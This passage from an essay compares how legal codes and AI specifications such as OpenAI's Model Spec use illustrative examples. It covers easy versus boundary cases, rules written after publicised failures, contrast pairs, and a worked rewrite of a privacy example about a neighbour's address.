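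The Indian Penal Code had already dealt with O'Brien's objection by making every illustration subject to the general exceptions. An AI specification has a similar problem when it labels an answer "Compliant", because the answer follows the principle in that section, but one more fact could bring in another principle that forbids it.

The same bill continued one story through several sections. In one example, Jim secretly bids for his brother Ron, the seller, through an unwitting friend. A later example adds that Jim would still be guilty if he had been in San Francisco at the time. O'Brien saw no real objection to continuing a story this way if the examples were close together. But the American Law Institute warns its Reporters that readers usually look up one problem rather than read from start to finish. If a specification continued a story this way, a model that received only the section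 with the later example would lack the facts about what Jim did.

The Institute wants its illustrations to be brief, with facts that "point unambiguously to a single definitive resolution". It contrasts them with law-school problems, which use many facts to suggest several competing answers. Reporters should normally write "bookends", cases in which the rule either clearly applies or clearly doesn't. To explore the cases in between, they can write a series of illustrations that changes one fact at a time, whether or not the outcome changes.

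OpenAI, by contrast, wants a few hard examples that each take a clear stance. According to the criteria it published in March 2026, it still tries to keep out "extraneous ambiguity or complexity". It also wants the rules themselves to be clear enough that one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt that another can recognise as clearly following or breaking them.

OpenAI's hard cases and the Institute's bookends are more alike than they seem. A case can have very simple facts and still be hard because two principles conflict, and both organisations want the reader to be sure of the outcome. The main difference is that a Reporter is supposed to illustrate a rule that the black letter already states, while OpenAI is free to settle a question in the example itself.

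Drafters also disagree about what to call the people in examples. The Institute prefers Arthur and Betty, or Settlor and Trustee, to A and B, because readers can follow them more easily. O'Brien agreed that names make an example more real, but pointed out that letters avoid cultural stereotyping and unfortunate associations with real people. The Model Spec uses roles, "User" and "Developer", which are easy to follow and don't suggest anyone's sex or nationality. Roles are probably the safest choice for a document that developers use in training.

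### Easy cases and hard ones

Before the October 2026 revision, Zvi Mowshowitz had already complained about overdetermined examples, which he considered the biggest general flaw in the February 2025 Model Spec. He wanted inconvenient cases that would show where the line was. One set of examples contrasted roasting a user who had explicitly asked for it with abusing the user's coworker. A reader could not tell whether a standing instruction to be rude would have been enough to permit the roast.

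He preferred an example in which a model refuses to answer what is essentially a question about the volume of a sphere because the user has made it sound suspicious. A model would normally answer that question, so only the suspicious wording can explain the refusal.

OpenAI's statement about hard prompts near a boundary came a year after that review, yet Mowshowitz made the same complaint about examples added in October 2026. This suggests that the later versions did not fix the problem, but it is only one critic's impression. Someone could check it by counting the overdetermined examples in each version. An example is overdetermined if removing any one of the considerations behind its outcome leaves the outcome unchanged.

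Easy examples are still useful because they give the reader a plain case to compare others with, as the motor-car does for Hart's rule about vehicles in a park. They are also safer to copy, because the cases most like them usually have the same outcome, and a reader who overfits to one will often be right by luck. Near a boundary, similar cases have opposite outcomes, so copying the nearest one fails much more often. Drafters also make mistakes near boundaries. In Example 5, the Treasury took a clear position on a disputed point and got it wrong, and the Tax Court struck the example down in *Walton*.

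The argument for boundary examples is that readers learn more from them than from easy ones. Entropy, which He and colleagues used to measure disagreement among judges, gives a rough estimate of how much more. An example removes about 0.08 bits of disagreement if 99 out of 100 readers would have reached the right outcome without it, and 1 bit, about twelve times as much, if they would have split evenly. Easy examples can also mislead by being extreme. If the example is a man who sent 200 messages, a reader may infer that 20 would be acceptable.

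That calculation covers only the case in the example. A reader learns more about other cases if she can see why this one came out as it did, so a boundary example needs a stated reason more than an easy one does.

A code meant for beginners should start with an easy example. Mowshowitz and OpenAI are probably right to want hard examples in an AI specification that has few, because a capable model already handles most easy cases. A developer can check this by deleting an example and seeing whether the model's answers change. Choosing examples at random is not enough, since random examples added almost nothing to the definitions in Spangher and colleagues' experiments.

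### Principles written after a publicised failure

In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that judges can make worse rules when they make them while deciding real disputes. He drew on psychological research showing that people judge how common something is partly by how easily an instance comes to mind. A judge who has just heard a vivid case will therefore tend to think it typical of the cases her rule will cover. Often it isn't, so the rule will fit the other cases badly. Schauer was challenging lawyers' traditional view that making rules this way is a strength of the common law because a real case shows judges consequences they might have missed.

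Jeffrey Rachlinski replied in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006) that people who write general rules without a case in front of them make characteristic mistakes of their own, so neither method is clearly better. Emily Sherwin suggested in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006) that judges' habit of studying earlier decisions may reduce some of the bias, because it exposes them to more varied facts.

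An AI company can combine the weaknesses of both methods. It writes general rules, as a legislature does, but may write them in response to a single incident. OpenAI lists failure modes that the public reports among the usual reasons for updating the Model Spec. An AI company also has no one who regularly brings it the opposite kind of case, as later litigants do for a court, although it can look for such cases in its records of how people use its models.

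Victoria's parliament handled a correction of this kind well in 2001. The law required some drivers to give a breath sample at "a police station or other place", and a court had held, in a decision that attracted publicity, that a police car was not such a place. Parliament changed the words to "a place or vehicle" and added an example that mentioned a police station, a public building, a police car and a "booze bus", which police use for roadside breath tests. O'Brien thought the example helpful, but doubted that adding it without changing the section's words would have been the best remedy. The example also helped by naming four locations, so nobody would think the section was about police cars.

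The danger is greater when the incident is distressing. In October 2025 OpenAI extended its self-harm section to cover delusion and mania, after press reports about people whose delusions grew during long conversations with ChatGPT. A drafter with those reports in mind might write an example in which a man believes he has overturned modern physics and the model gently questions his state of mind.

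Suppose 1,000 people bring a model a theory like his, and 20 of them are becoming ill (the numbers are invented). The others are hobbyists, students and novelists. The drafter has read about the 20, and the example suits them, but it would teach a model to insult the other 980. A drafter who used Anthropic's method of imagining everyone who might send the same message would consider the 980 too. The 20 may still deserve more weight, because the harm to them could be far worse, but the drafter should decide that deliberately.

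A second example would help more than a longer principle. In it, a hobbyist with an equally mistaken theory mentions that he has shown it to friends over dinner and asks where the algebra goes wrong. The model finds the error and doesn't mention his health. The drafter should also invent the facts of both examples, because a reader may treat any detail copied from the incident as part of the rule.

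### Four techniques

The hobbyist and the man who may be ill form a contrast pair. Such a pair should keep readers from deciding new cases by the facts that both examples share, here the grand theory about physics. Three other techniques guard against different mistakes. Stating the reason for a decision should save readers from guessing it. Saying which facts matter should keep a striking detail from outweighing the rest. Varying the incidental facts should keep readers from thinking the rule applies in only one setting.

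Varying the examples has the best experimental support, because Gick and Holyoak's participants learned more from two stories in different settings than from one. Stating which facts matter also has some support, since accountants given guidance on how to weight the facts relied less on an example, though they still relied on it.

The evidence for giving reasons with examples is less direct. Explaining the assistant's values helped in Anthropic's training experiments, but Zhang and colleagues found that specific subrules worked about as well as explanations. Neither team tested a reason printed beside an example.

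The case for contrast pairs rests mostly on drafters' experience. The Indian illustrations of the ring and the watch use them, and the American Law Institute recommends something close to them. But the accountants who saw examples with opposite outcomes responded as if they had seen only the affirmative one. Perhaps they needed an explanation of the difference. Victoria's example about the mobile phone seller includes one, stating that the householder's consent failed because she gave it face to face. No one has tested whether such an explanation is enough to make readers use both examples in a pair.

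### The address example in three steps

The example for the invented privacy rule, "Do not disclose a private person's personal information", misleads in several ways. The table applies the four techniques to it in three steps, each adding to the previous step's text.

| Step | Text | Misreading it should remove | Length so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A user asks for a neighbour's home address. The model refuses to give it. | None | 14 words |
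| Add a reason and state that one fact does not matter | …because a private person should decide who learns such things about her. It does not matter that she lives nearby. | The rule protects people who live close to the user | 34 words |
| Vary the incidental facts | The model would also refuse to give a former colleague's diagnosis or the name of a stranger's gym. | The rule covers only homes and addresses | 52 words |
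| Add a contrasting case | If the user asks for the address of the dental practice next door, the model gives it, because a business is not a private person. | The model must refuse every address, or anything about next door | 77 words |

The reason needs the most care. "Because someone could use it to find her" fits an address but not a diagnosis, so a reader who relied on it would narrow the rule again. The reason in the table covers both, but it also implies that the model may disclose the address if the neighbour agrees, which the rule does not say. If the drafter wants that exception, it belongs in the rule.

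The diagnosis and the gym have little in common except that they are facts about a private person, so readers have few other shared features to mistake for the point of the rule. A telephone number and a date of birth would have worked less well, because both are also found in official records. Some readers might doubt that the name of a gym is personal information, so including it also settles a small question about the rule.

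The dental practice example changes whose address the user wants but keeps the request and location almost the same. Its stated reason explains this difference for readers who might otherwise follow only the refusal.

The final version is more than five times as long as the original and almost ten times as long as the rule. If a specification had 100 examples and each grew by the same amount, it would gain 6,300 words, or roughly 8,400 tokens, which is about a quarter of the length of Claude's constitution. The sentence about living nearby adds very little once the example includes the former colleague and the stranger, and cutting it shortens the example to 69 words. A developer could find other sentences to cut by testing a model with each one removed, and could reserve examples this detailed for rules that models misread.

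The longer example still doesn't help with a request to summarise a letter that contains the neighbour's address. In each of its cases the model either refuses or gives everything the user asked for, so a reader would need another example as a pattern for a partial answer.

Most of the cases in it are also easy, and Mowshowitz could fairly complain that they don't show where the line is. A dentist who sees patients at home would be a harder case, because her home address is also her business address. The drafter could have the model give the address if the dentist advertises it, because the dentist has already chosen to share it with strangers.
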